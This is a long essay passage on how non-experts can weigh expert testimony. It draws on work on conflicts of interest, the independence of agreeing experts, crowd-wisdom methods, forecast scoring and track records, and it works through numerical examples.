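Some writers think the charge of trespassing is itself harmful. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the question of who draws a field's boundaries. If its members decide, they can dismiss any critic as an outsider. *in defense of linus pauling*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, claiming that when a field is bad enough, a clever outsider is often more correct than its specialists. It gives nutrition, psychology, education and economics as examples, and argues that Pauling's advice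 did much less harm than the mainstream nutritional advice of his day.

Outsiders are sometimes right. Benjamin Jesty, who protected his family from smallpox in 1774, was a farmer with no medical credentials. But people remember the outsiders who turned out to be right and forget most of the others, so a list of successes is little evidence of how often outsiders are right. The advice also requires a layperson to know which fields are unreliable, and the people most eager to call a field unreliable are often the outsiders competing with it.

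It is more practical to look at how an outsider behaves toward the field. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognized, but only if the trespasser also knows how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne suggests working with a colleague from the other field who can say whether an idea sounds right. A layperson can check whether an author has such a collaborator, but this isn't a strong safeguard. Pauling's collaborator in medicine, Cameron, believed in vitamin C as firmly as he did.

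Passing on a field's view takes much less expertise than overruling it. Few family doctors are epidemiologists, but one who tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism is repeating what the specialists have found, and needs only to have read their findings correctly.

### Who gains from the answer

Specialists who stay in their own field may still have a stake in what they say. Goldman considers this one of the easier things for a layperson to find out. He says that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the listener should trust the other, provided they are otherwise equal.

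His evidence that interests matter is a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavorable in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organizations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose that company and nonprofit researchers examined equally good drugs, that the nonprofit studies were always right, and that company researchers never criticized a good drug. Out of every 100 drugs, 38 would then be poor, and company researchers would criticize only five of them. They would find the other 33 acceptable, along with all 62 good drugs. A favorable company study would therefore be only about 1.15 times as common for a good drug as for a poor one, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it. An unfavorable company study would prove that the drug was poor.

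The real gap may have a more innocent explanation. Companies may have paid only for studies of drugs that already looked promising, in which case the favorable studies could all be correct, or they may have chosen not to publish disappointing studies. A layperson who sees only the published conclusions can't tell these explanations apart, but can still give extra weight to anyone whose conclusion costs them money.

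Knowing a person's interests helps much more in judging their answers than in judging their competence. A surgeon earns money by operating, and so does a fraud posing as one. Rejecting everyone with something to gain would also rule out most people who have ever practiced the skill.

Goldman worries more about interests that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for grants may all overstate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders, or may all overlook evidence because nobody in the field has the background to notice it. Comparing two members of the field won't reveal this, since both have the same interest. Experts in a neighboring field might point it out, but they may be competing for the same money.

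### When the seller also makes the diagnosis

A conflict of interest is hardest to avoid when the same person diagnoses a problem and charges to fix it. Economists call such services credence goods because, even afterward, the buyer has to trust that they were needed. If a mechanic replaces a part that didn't need replacing, the car runs perfectly afterward. The customer has paid for an unnecessary part but sees the result that normally distinguishes a good mechanic from a bad one.

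Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who did not need treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. In 28% of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment.

Some of these dentists may have made an honest mistake. But dentists with free appointments recommended unnecessary treatment more often than busy ones, which mistakes alone wouldn't explain. Under ordinary conditions, the patient also received fewer such recommendations when he appeared to have higher social status. Appearing better informed didn't make a significant difference. All of these dentists were trained, so checking their credentials would not have revealed a problem.

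A second opinion helps, within limits. Suppose that 20 patients in every 100 need a filling, that dentists always notice when one is needed, and that they recommend one to 28% of the others. They recommend fillings to the 20 who need them and to about 22 who don't, so a patient who is told to have a filling needs it about 47% of the time. If a second dentist independently agrees, the figure rises to about 76%. The gain is smaller if the tooth has a faint mark that makes every dentist more likely to recommend a filling.

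A dentist giving a second opinion shouldn't know what the first one said, because that could influence the answer. It is even better if the second dentist won't be doing the work. A patient can say at the start, "I'm only here for an opinion, and I'll have any treatment done elsewhere," which removes most of the reason to exaggerate how much treatment is needed.

### Why disclosure can backfire

The standard remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests and let clients adjust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Participants guessed how much money a jar held after seeing it briefly from a distance. Their advisers had a closer look and offered an estimate. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The researchers told some participants how their adviser was paid.

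Advisers who earned more for high guesses gave higher estimates, and they went higher still when they knew the guessers had been told about this conflict of interest. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a jar is worth $18. If the conflict is secret, the adviser might say $22 and the guesser $21. If it is disclosed, the adviser might say $26, and the guesser might take off $3 and say $23, which is further from the truth.

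The researchers suggest that some advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. Others may feel they have no further duty to be fair once they have given a warning.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because turning it down would have looked like an accusation. A patient whose doctor says "I should mention that I get a fee if you join this trial" may find it harder to refuse than one who heard nothing.

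Warning people about a bias can even raise trust. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied men with early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation are both reasonable treatments. Patients whose surgeons told them that surgeons tend to favor surgery were more likely to choose it than patients who heard no such warning, perhaps because the admission made the surgeon seem honest. The surgeons who gave the warning also recommended surgery more strongly, so a second experiment randomly assigned who heard a warning, and there too the warning raised trust in the surgeon.

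Disclosure works better when advisers can still avoid the conflict of interest. In a 2014 study, *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein found that people who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often turned down the arrangement that created it, so that they could say they had none.

The pressure in the 2013 experiments weakened when clients learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. A patient can arrange all of this by looking up a doctor's payments beforehand, where a public database exists, and by going home before answering.

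## Agreement among experts

A patient who doubts a doctor's advice can ask other doctors. If five recommend an operation and one advises against it, following the five seems sensible if each of them assessed the case independently. If four of the five only read the fifth's notes and signed off, the patient has one independent opinion for the operation and one against it.

### What a second believer adds

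Goldman uses likelihood ratios to work out how much a second opinion should change a layperson's confidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert affirms it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The expert is four times as likely to affirm the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the affirmation should raise the layperson's confidence from 50% to 80%.

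Now a second expert affirms it too. Write H for the claim being true, X for the first expert affirming it and Y for the second doing so. P(X | H) means the probability that the first expert affirms the claim if it is true. The ratio for the two experts together is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the first expert's ratio, which is 4. The second is the probability that the second person shares the first expert's belief if it is true, divided by the probability that they share it if it is false. If those probabilities are equal, the second bracket is 1 and the total doesn't change. The second person's agreement adds evidence for the belief only if they are more likely to share it when it is true than when it is false.

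Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers. A slavish follower is certain to share the guru's belief whether it is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, which equals 1. It also equals 1 for a less devoted follower who adopts 40% of the guru's beliefs without regard to their truth, because 0.4 ÷ 0.4 is 1. Goldman calls both kinds of follower non-discriminating reflectors.

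Two opinions are conditionally independent if only the truth of the matter explains their agreement. A second expert who is independent in this sense and as good as the first also has a ratio of 4, so when the two agree, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. Two such experts will agree on about 68% of questions because both are usually right, so frequent agreement is not itself a sign of copying.

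The table compares different second believers, always after the first expert has affirmed the claim.

| Second person | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Second person's ratio | Chance the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the first expert blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Copies three times in four, otherwise judges independently | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 83% |
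| Checks the first expert's reasoning and catches half of the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |
| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Has different weaknesses, so the two share half as many mistakes as independent experts would | 78% | 10% | 7.8 | 97% |

The checker in the third row depends heavily on the first expert but would have objected to half of the mistakes. Goldman accepts that such checking can add weight to agreement, as can reaching the conclusion by a separate route. The last row follows Barnett's observation in *Belief Dependence* that agreement between people who rarely err on the same questions is worth more than agreement between independent people.

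Headcounts can therefore mislead badly. Suppose a leader and ten blind followers affirm a claim, and two independent experts, each as reliable as the leader, deny it. The eleven count as one opinion with a ratio of 4, and the two dissenters have a combined ratio of 16. The odds are 4 to 16, so the claim has a 20% chance of being true. If each follower had copied the leader only three-quarters of the time, the chance would be 58%. If all eleven had judged independently, the claim would be almost certain.

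Goldman would not tell a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. He assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Credentials reflect agreement among examiners, so they also lose value if the examiners simply defer to one another.

A layperson often doesn't know which experts copied their views from others. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople may assume experts formed their views independently until they have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees because people in the same field so often learn from the same expert.

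Experts' opinions can be dependent even if the experts have never met or shared a teacher. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. Dawn uses one and says the chick is female. Millions of people use the other and say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because everyone who uses the second method gets the same answer, so millions of them provide no more evidence than one. Similarly, five doctors who separately read the same mislabeled blood test will all reach the same wrong diagnosis.

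By Barnett's general test, a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. A layperson can sometimes apply this test, for example to a spokesperson whose employer decides what they say.

### Followers as judges of their leader

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that a layperson who has already counted one person's opinion should never be swayed further by someone whose opinion depends completely on it. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language review of this debate, illustrate the objection with a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe the forecast, a newcomer has more reason to believe it too, because these people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are hopeless at predicting the weather.

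Coady objects that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they should change as the layperson learns more. Goldman assumes in his calculation that the leader's reliability is known, but it usually isn't.

Suppose a claimant is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 80% of the time, or an impostor who guesses. If the claimant endorses a claim that had a 50% chance of being true, that chance rises to 65%. The layperson then learns that a friend who knows the claimant's record has adopted the same view. This friend would follow a genuine expert 90% of the time but an impostor only 30% of the time. The chance that the claimant is an expert therefore rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that the claim is true rises to about 73%. More friends like this would raise it further, but never above 80%, because even a genuine expert is right only 80% of the time.

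Coady therefore seems right about a layperson who is still trying to find out whether someone is an expert. This is compatible with Goldman's formula, though. From the layperson's point of view, the friend is more likely to agree when the claim is true, because true claims come more often from genuine experts, whom the friend tends to follow. Barnett adds that all the evidence comes from the friend's favorable judgment of the claimant, so someone who already knew about that judgment would learn nothing more from hearing that the friend had adopted the claimant's view.

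A guru's large following is not evidence of expertise, since his followers would be just as devoted to a fraud. For a following to count as evidence, its members must also have judged their leader separately. Coady discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Suppose two patients pick the same healer from their own impressions. A third has a worse impression but reasons that two people outweigh one, and picks the healer anyway. Everyone after that can reason the same way, so the choices of a hundred patients may reflect the impressions of only two.

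### Accusations of groupthink

A layperson can easily find out that nearly all climate scientists agree humans are warming the planet, because the press reports it. Levy points out that people who reject a consensus therefore tend to attack how it arose. Climate contrarians accuse scientists of groupthink, by which they mean that scientists hide their doubts under political pressure or go along with their colleagues.

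Scientists' dependence on one another cannot settle whether their agreement is good evidence, because good science requires such dependence. In Levy's example, a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and rightly loses confidence in a hypothesis that conflicts with the theory. Scientists also abandon a line of research because others in the field have found it unproductive.

Experts can also depend too much on others, but Levy argues that only someone who knows the field can tell when they do. Computational linguists and glaciologists, for example, probably have good reasons to defer to others on different matters and to different degrees. Laypeople who think scientists should always judge for themselves may mistake normal cooperation for corruption.

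Levy's point is strong, but a large consensus can be good evidence even if there is a lot of copying. Suppose 20 experts affirm a claim, and 19 of them each copy the first three-quarters of the time and otherwise judge independently. The chance that the claim is true is still about 99%. Such a consensus would be nearly worthless only if the copying were almost total or the experts shared a faulty method or faulty data. A layperson can therefore ask anyone who alleges groupthink which of these happened. The answer may still be hard to check, since usually only people who understand a field's methods can see a shared flaw in them.

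A small majority of experts is less helpful to a novice than near-unanimity. Goldman thinks a novice may be justified in siding with the majority when it includes almost all the experts. When the split is closer, the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent, and the novice often can't tell whether it is.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Sometimes most people in a group are wrong and a few know better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer in such cases without an answer key. In the paper's example, most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who disagree probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

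Counting only confident votes doesn't help, because both sides are about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues therefore also ask people to predict how others will vote. People who vote "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who vote "no" expect to be in the minority. The average predicted share for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share. "No" gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

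Two possible worlds show why this works. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania, but 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, below the average prediction. Yes wins the vote in both worlds, but it gets a smaller share than predicted only in the world where it is wrong.

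Prelec and colleagues prove that no method that uses only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even when the voters are perfectly logical. Their proof uses a simplified model with two questions, and the second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The table shows what logical voters would say in that model.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
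| --- | --- | --- |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, although the correct answers are different. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

On 490 questions with two possible answers, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than majority voting and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could be due to chance.

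The gain depended heavily on the type of question, with errors falling by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on 80 trivia questions. The capital questions suited the method especially well because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which invites the same mistake as the Philadelphia question. The online participants who answered the trivia questions usually predicted a fairly even split, so few answers could be much more popular than predicted.

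The test with artworks is closer to the problem of finding experts. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students with no art training judged whether each of 90 works would sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging that it would, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared assumption once per person. In practice, the surprisingly popular method classified a work as expensive if about 25% of the voters did, instead of requiring 50%, which removed the bias toward low prices.

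The method can't do better than the evidence people have, so it will fail if nobody in the group has heard of Harrisburg or if the available evidence points the wrong way. People can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

A more serious weakness for someone trying to spot an impostor is that misinformed people can also see themselves as a knowledgeable minority. Suppose that 10% of a group believe a quack's theory and predict that 20% will share their belief, while the other 90% predict that only 3% will. The average prediction is 4.7%, well below the actual 10%, so the quack's theory is surprisingly popular. The proof rules this out by assuming that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false,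 but real people may badly underestimate how many others believe something false.

### People who agree with others

Another method uses agreement to identify accurate people rather than correct answers. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows that, on questions with two possible answers, people who agree with others more often tend to be more accurate.

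Two people answering a yes-or-no question agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p*, the other with probability *q*, and they err independently, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If Ann is right 70% of the time, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 66% of questions, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. If Ann is right only 40% of the time, the better judge agrees with her less often (42% versus 48%). To avoid relying on one person, Kurvers and colleagues average each member's agreement with everyone else in the group. This works only if the members are right more than half the time on average.

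They tested this on four sets of existing data. The correlations compare how people ranked on agreement with how they ranked on accuracy.

| Task | People | Questions | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer on images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
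| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These correlations are much higher than those between status and accuracy in Burgman's workshops. The good performers gave similar answers, while the poor ones made different mistakes. About 20 to 30 answers per person were enough to pick out the better performers, and the method worked even in groups of three.

The doctors in these tests were all genuine, but the same formula suggests how an impostor would do. Over 25 images, someone who guesses would agree with any doctor on 12 or 13, while two doctors who are each right 85% of the time and err independently would agree on 18 or 19. A patient with one mole can't run this test, but a clinic could give it to job applicants. The test should use about as many images of cancer as of harmless moles, because otherwise an applicant who calls every mole harmless will agree with the doctors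 most of the time.

The method can't identify who is right when the majority is wrong. Kurvers and colleagues call such cases "wicked" and suggest the surprisingly popular method for them. If every question were like the one about Philadelphia, the people who agreed most with others would know the least. This was roughly true in the economics experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues, where the popular answer was usually wrong.

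Copying is a problem here too. Kurvers and colleagues ran simulations in which people's answers tended to match an opinion leader's, and agreement with others still correlated with accuracy in almost every case. But they assumed that everyone had this tendency equally, and they warn that the method can fail otherwise. Suppose a group contains a guru who is right 60% of the time, ten followers who always copy the guru, and five independent experts who are right 90% of the time. Everyone is right more than half the time, but the guru and the followers each agree with the rest of the group 86% of the time on average, compared with 64% for each expert. The method would therefore rank all eleven above the experts.

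## Track records and tests

Counting right answers would have exposed the guru in the last example. Over 50 questions, each independent expert would get about 45 right, while the guru and each of the ten followers would get about 30. But someone has to know the right answers to count them, and a layperson usually doesn't.

Goldman points out that non-experts can check some expert claims by waiting. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see the answer. Someone who keeps predicting eclipses correctly must have a way of knowing that other people lack, and an onlooker can work this out without learning any astronomy. Similarly, few people know how to fix a broken air conditioner, but everyone in the room can feel the cold air once it works. Since some things mend by themselves, Goldman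 adds that the treated case should recover faster than untreated ones.

A juror cannot research the records of two opposing witnesses. Goldman suggests that a few proven experts can give us reason to trust many others, because the people they train have probably learned the same methods, and because they can judge colleagues they didn't train. He concedes that some experts teach better than others, so a diploma from a proven expert is weaker evidence than the person's own track record.

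### How long a record has to be

Suppose a genuine expert answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an impostor flips a coin. The expert is then 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 times as likely as the impostor to get a question right, and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 times as likely to get it wrong. Multiplying these ratios together, one for each answer, gives the likelihood ratio for the whole record. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that one claimant in four is genuine.

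| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claimant is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 right out of 10 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 7 right out of 10 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 14 right out of 20 | 5.2 | 63% |
| 35 right out of 50 | 61 | 95% |
| 1 right out of 1, where a guess works once in a thousand | 700 | 99.6% |

The middle three rows have the same success rate, but seven correct answers out of ten is only modest evidence of expertise, while 35 out of 50 is strong. The length of the record a layperson needs also depends on how often experts are right. If they are right only 60% of the time, it takes about 200 answers to get a likelihood ratio near 60.

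The bottom row shows why Goldman cares about questions with many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first planned a moon landing had countless possible procedures. Nobody is likely to get such things right by luck, so one success can be better evidence than 50 yes-or-no answers. The answer could still be copied, though, since anyone can take an eclipse date from an almanac, just as Max could ring his mathematician friend.

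Luck is also a bigger problem when many people take part. If 1,024 people each guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right. A newspaper could then interview someone with a perfect record and no skill. An expert who is right 70% of the time has only a 2.8% chance of getting all ten right. If 36 such experts joined the guessers, a person with a perfect score would be about equally likely to be an expert or a guesser.

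The remedy is to ask for new predictions. A guesser has a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the next ten right, compared with 65% for the expert. It also helps to know how many predictions a person has made in total. A swindler can tell half of 1,024 strangers that a stock will rise this week and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this each week with only those who got the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one stranger has seen ten correct predictions and may trust the swindler enough to invest.

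### Scoring forecasts

Many experts give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and a single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. The scorer writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the result. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

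Because the score squares each error, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying rain is certain.

A forecaster's average score is the sum of two parts. The first is a penalty for poor calibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second, called refinement, is low when the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. The table shows five invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 20 of them rainy.

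| Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Refinement | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every day | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% every day | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 80% on 20 days, 16 of them rainy, and 5% on the rest | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100% on those same 20 days and 0% on the rest | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5% on those same 20 days and 80% on the rest | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows only how often it rains. The third and fourth know much more about the weather, although the fourth is overconfident. The last has the worst score, but the forecasts would be useful to anyone who noticed that they were reversed. A layperson who checks only calibration, as in the experiments on confident advisers, would rate the first forecaster as highly as the third.

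Simple counts of correct predictions can mislead too. The first forecaster would have been right on 80 of the 100 days by saying "no rain" every day. Any record therefore needs to be compared with the results of a simple rule like this, as well as with coin flips.

Most public forecasts are never scored. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) notes that The Economist's widely read annual forecast gave no hint in its 2011 edition of the revolutions in the Arab world or the Japanese earthquake. Readers forget each edition before anyone can compare it with events. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many old long-range forecasts were too vague to score or depended on information that is now hard to find. A forecast that a currency "could come under pressure" can never be proved wrong, so it helps to ask for a number and a date.

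### Questions with known answers

A layperson who can't wait years for results can test experts on questions whose answers somebody already has. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for doing this in the 1980s, and engineers and public agencies have since used it for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method of its kind.

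An analyst asks a panel of experts about quantities in their own field. One question for a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. Each expert gives three numbers: a middle estimate, a low figure that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, the truth should fall outside an expert's range about one time in ten. If it falls outside on five of ten questions, either the expert's ranges are too narrow or an event with about a one in 600 chance has happened.

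Cooke calls the first score statistical accuracy. It measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. Anyone could do well on it by giving enormous ranges, so the second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ones. The product of the two is the expert's overall score. It determines how much weight the analyst gives the expert when combining the panel's estimates for the questions nobody can answer yet, and some experts get none.

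*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 of these studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% threshold, which means that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do that badly less than one time in 20. An earlier paper, Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation*, found much the same in 33 of the studies.

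The participants were credentialed specialists answering questions from their own field, so a layperson who accepts only people with well-judged ranges as genuine experts will reject most of them. The test measures how well people state their uncertainty, and a specialist whose ranges are too narrow may still be much closer to the truth than a layperson. These studies included no laypeople or impostors for comparison.

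Weighting the experts by score beat weighting them equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The researchers set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked them on the other 20%, repeating this with different splits. The weighted combination gave narrower ranges but was slightly less statistically accurate. For single best estimates, the most common method, averaging everyone's middle estimate, typically had errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted combination's. In the Salmonella case, that average was 533, while the true answer was 200. Combining the experts' full ranges, even with equal weights, came close to 200.

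Cooke and colleagues tested whether the high scorers were just lucky on a dozen questions. They shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert got an answer to the first question from one real expert, an answer to the second from another, and so on. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy should land in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Cooke is assessing his own method, but the data are public and the result is far too strong to be a fluke.

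A patient can't test a surgeon this way, because writing good questions takes knowledge of the field and analyzing the answers takes a fair amount of statistics. The method suits a hospital or a ministry. A layperson can still borrow the idea by asking a contractor for a range of likely costs on several finished jobs, then comparing the ranges with the bills.

### Tetlock's forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades tracking the accuracy of political experts' predictions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 people. The experts were badly overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

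Tetlock rejects the common summary of the study, which compares experts to chimpanzees throwing darts. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were terrible. However, neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own specialty made much difference. *Forecasting Tournaments* adds that the study didn't give experts incentives to perform at their best.

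Style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. Foxes forecast better, but Tetlock said on WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would still be overrepresented in any list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years. This follows from chance, since someone who makes 20 bold predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 64% chance of getting at least one right.

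Fame therefore tends to go to overconfident experts. The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. In *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2006), people who habitually weighed both sides were less overconfident (correlation 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Tetlock thinks causation runs both ways, since journalists like confident quotations and confident people like to be quoted. The correlation with prominence is modest. Under the bell-curve assumption, the more balanced of two experts would be the less prominent one about 59% of the time. It is still a reason not to count television appearances in someone's favor.

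Specialists do have an advantage in some subjects. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. All of the forecasts could be scored by 2022.

| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
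| --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changed borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the proliferation specialists' advantage came from being better at saying which countries would go nuclear. They also exaggerated the danger less than the others did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. On borders, the specialists had no advantage.

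The study is small. The 1988 round had 13 forecasters, four of them nuclear specialists, and the 1997 round had 34, with 11 nuclear and nine border specialists. Only five of the 42 long-range nuclear questions ended in a change, so a few events decided the scores. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. When events are this rare, even a 25-year record depends partly on luck.

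While waiting for results, a layperson can at least check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, independent of other years, the risk over a century is about 63%. A forecaster who gives 1% for both the year and the century hasn't thought about it. Passing this check shows only that a person can reason about probability.

### Whether a field has experts at all

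The nuclear and border results suggest that, before comparing any two claimants, a layperson should ask whether anyone in the field can do what they are offering.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their members performed in studies of expert judgment. Weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and grain inspectors did well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers did badly, and doctors and nurses appeared on both lists. Shanteau argued that the difference came more from the tasks than from the people. Those who did well mostly assess things that don't change during the assessment, such as soil or cattle. They see similar cases repeatedly, find out whether they were right, and can break a problem into parts. Those who did badly mostly predict what people will do, case by case, and seldom learn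 the outcome.

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the successful hunches of fire commanders, set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback to learn those regularities. Neonatal nurses can meet both conditions when they sense that a baby is developing an infection. People who pick individual stocks fail the first because prices already reflect what most investors know, so their confidence and years of experience are weak evidence of skill.

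Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a field can make up for slow feedback with a good theory. Astronomers can predict the eclipse of 2130, for example, from laws that have passed many other tests. A profession can also be skilled at some of its tasks and not at others. An economist may be able to explain how a tariff raises prices but not predict when the next recession will start, and an impostor gains when people take the first ability as evidence of the second.

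The philosopher Moti Mizrahi goes much further and denies that expert judgment is evidence at all when the answer is unknown. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that an expert's opinion counts as evidence only if expert judgments are reliable, and that experiments show they are not, because experts often do little better than novices or chance. He says nobody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time.

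Mizrahi cites studies suggesting that training does not protect experts from common mental errors. Judges' sentences shift toward an irrelevant number that someone has mentioned, doctors choose differently when the same treatment is described by its losses instead of its gains, and the order of examples affects professional philosophers' judgments. He also searched a research database for comparisons of experts and novices, and the results included a review in which students' judgments were slightly more accurate than experts'.

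Douglas Walton, who studied forms of argument, objected that Mizrahi leaves out the other premises an appeal to an expert needs, and Markus Seidel called him a radical skeptic about expertise. Mizrahi replies that neither has shown why an expert's word should count in the first place.

The watch is a poor example for his purpose. A twelve-hour dial has 720 minutes, so a stopped watch shows the right one about 0.14% of the time. A watch that showed the right minute 55% of the time would be about 400 times as likely to be right as a guess, and if two such watches agreed, they would almost certainly be right. On a yes-or-no question, 55% accuracy is still evidence, though weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

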